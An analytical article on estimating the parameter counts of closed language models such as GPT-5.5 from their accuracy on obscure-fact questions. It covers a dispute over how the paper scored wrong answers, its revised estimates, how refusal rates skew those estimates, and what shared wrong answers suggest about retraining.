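The first version of Li's paper attracted attention on Twitter for estimating that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In that version, a model lost one point for each wrong answer, so it could score below zero on a tier if it guessed badly. According to the paper, negative tier scores were left unchanged, but Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code raised them to zero.

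The adjustment mostly helped small models, which guess more and refuse less. Without it, the average score of models under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Because the adjustment raised the small models' scores, it narrowed the range of scores across all the open-weight models, so each point of accuracy corresponded to a larger difference in size. The method estimated that a model scoring ten points higher than another was 4.8 times as large with the adjustment, but only 2.3 times as large without it.

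Benjamin and Lawrence removed the scoring adjustment, dropped the 131 questions they considered faulty, and estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. Most of the difference came from the scoring. In a reply posted under *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li reported that changing the scoring alone lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 without thinking mode from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

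Models with published sizes offer a partial check on the two methods. All figures are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Actual size | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |

The corrected method does much better on Kimi K2.5, which is the most relevant to GPT-5.5 because it is the largest of the four models with a known size. But Kimi K2.5 is also one of the landmarks used to sort the questions, which inflates its score. Across all the open-weight models, the corrected method fits worse. Removing the adjustment lowered $R^2$ from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% range from a factor of 3 in each direction to nearly 6. For GPT-5.5, that range is 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters. One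 commenter on the post objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary, so there was little reason to prefer one that predicts known sizes less well.

That argument relies on the fit to open-weight models, which Li's reply suggests can't settle the matter. Li compared different penalties, treatments of negative scores and sets of models, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two combinations fit similarly well, with $R^2$ values of 0.92 and 0.88, but gave estimates of 8.3 trillion and 3.1 trillion respectively. Li had originally chosen the settings with the highest $R^2$, but now concluded that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

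The revised paper drops the penalty, so no tier can score below zero and the dispute over the adjustment no longer applies. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion, and the critics' figure is at its lower edge. Other changes also affected the estimate, since scoring without the penalty had given 7.6 trillion in Li's earlier reply.

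Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers favours models that guess. With no penalty, the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses to answer, is 2.2 trillion parameters, about four times the 538 billion estimated for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses often. A one-point penalty brings both estimates to 1.2 trillion.

Even the stated range may be too narrow for the largest models. Li tested the revised method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. But the method was far off for some models, putting a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia at about 490 billion and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion. Only a couple of open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion requires extending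 the line past nearly all the data. If the line has begun to bend at that size, the true figure would be higher.

Benjamin and Lawrence offer the estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as evidence of how much the answer depends on the method, not as the model's true size. They and Li still agree that the trend is log-linear, that total parameters matter more, and that there is no clear improvement at a given size. Both sides also think the basic idea deserves more careful work.

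That work may get harder. A commenter on the same post expects the method to underestimate the size of future models, because developers may see little commercial value in training on the rarest facts. A large model trained on fewer of those facts would score like a smaller one and fall below the trend in every forecast based on today's models.

### Do gains at the frontier come from size?

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on *SimpleQA Verified*, 55.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Later that year, the top score on *AA-Omniscience* was 39%. Developers have released several generations of models since September 2025, so neither score shows what the best models of late 2026 can recall.

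Li's revised results are more recent, although they predate GPT-6. GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 83.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 82.6%, Claude Fable 5 with 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the ranking because Li used it to sort the questions.

If accuracy depended only on model size, the scores of successive releases would imply some strange changes in size. The last column below shows the size implied by each score, using the revised line.

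| Model | Accuracy | Size implied by the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 634 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Anthropic is unlikely to have cut Opus, its most capable line of models, to a fifth of its size over two releases. The later versions decline many more questions, which lowers their scores regardless of how much they know. So when a model refuses often, its score is better evidence of its minimum size than of its actual size.

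GPT-5.5 provides stronger evidence for an effect of size. Its accuracy on the sixth tier was 67%, up from 44% for GPT-5. A greater willingness to guess probably doesn't explain its lead, because the size estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro stays between 4.6 and 5.7 trillion parameters whether the scoring deducts nothing or two points for each wrong answer. Li takes the result as a sign that OpenAI built a substantially larger model. That is plausible, but more training text or longer training could also raise accuracy on rare facts, and OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training data.

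Web search would remove the link between accuracy and size, since a small model can look up an obscure date. Li excluded search-assisted results when comparing *SimpleQA* scores with size. The evidence that the closed models in the main test did not use search is indirect. None of those in the ranking scored above about 28% on the most obscure tier, and a model with hidden access to search should have done much better.

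Shared wrong answers can help show whether two releases use the same network. Separately trained models rarely invent the same false date for an obscure museum, but two versions of one network often do. On hard questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For models from different developers, the median was zero. GPT-5 Pro is therefore probably the same network as GPT-5, and its 1.2-point lead is probably unrelated to parameter count.

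From GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, by contrast, each new release shared less than 10% of its wrong answers with the one before. Li interprets this as evidence that OpenAI retrained the model each time. Each comparison involves only 11 to 48 shared errors, and Benjamin and Lawrence did not check this part of the work in detail. Retraining also would not show that the model's size changed, because a developer can train a new network with the same number of parameters on different text.
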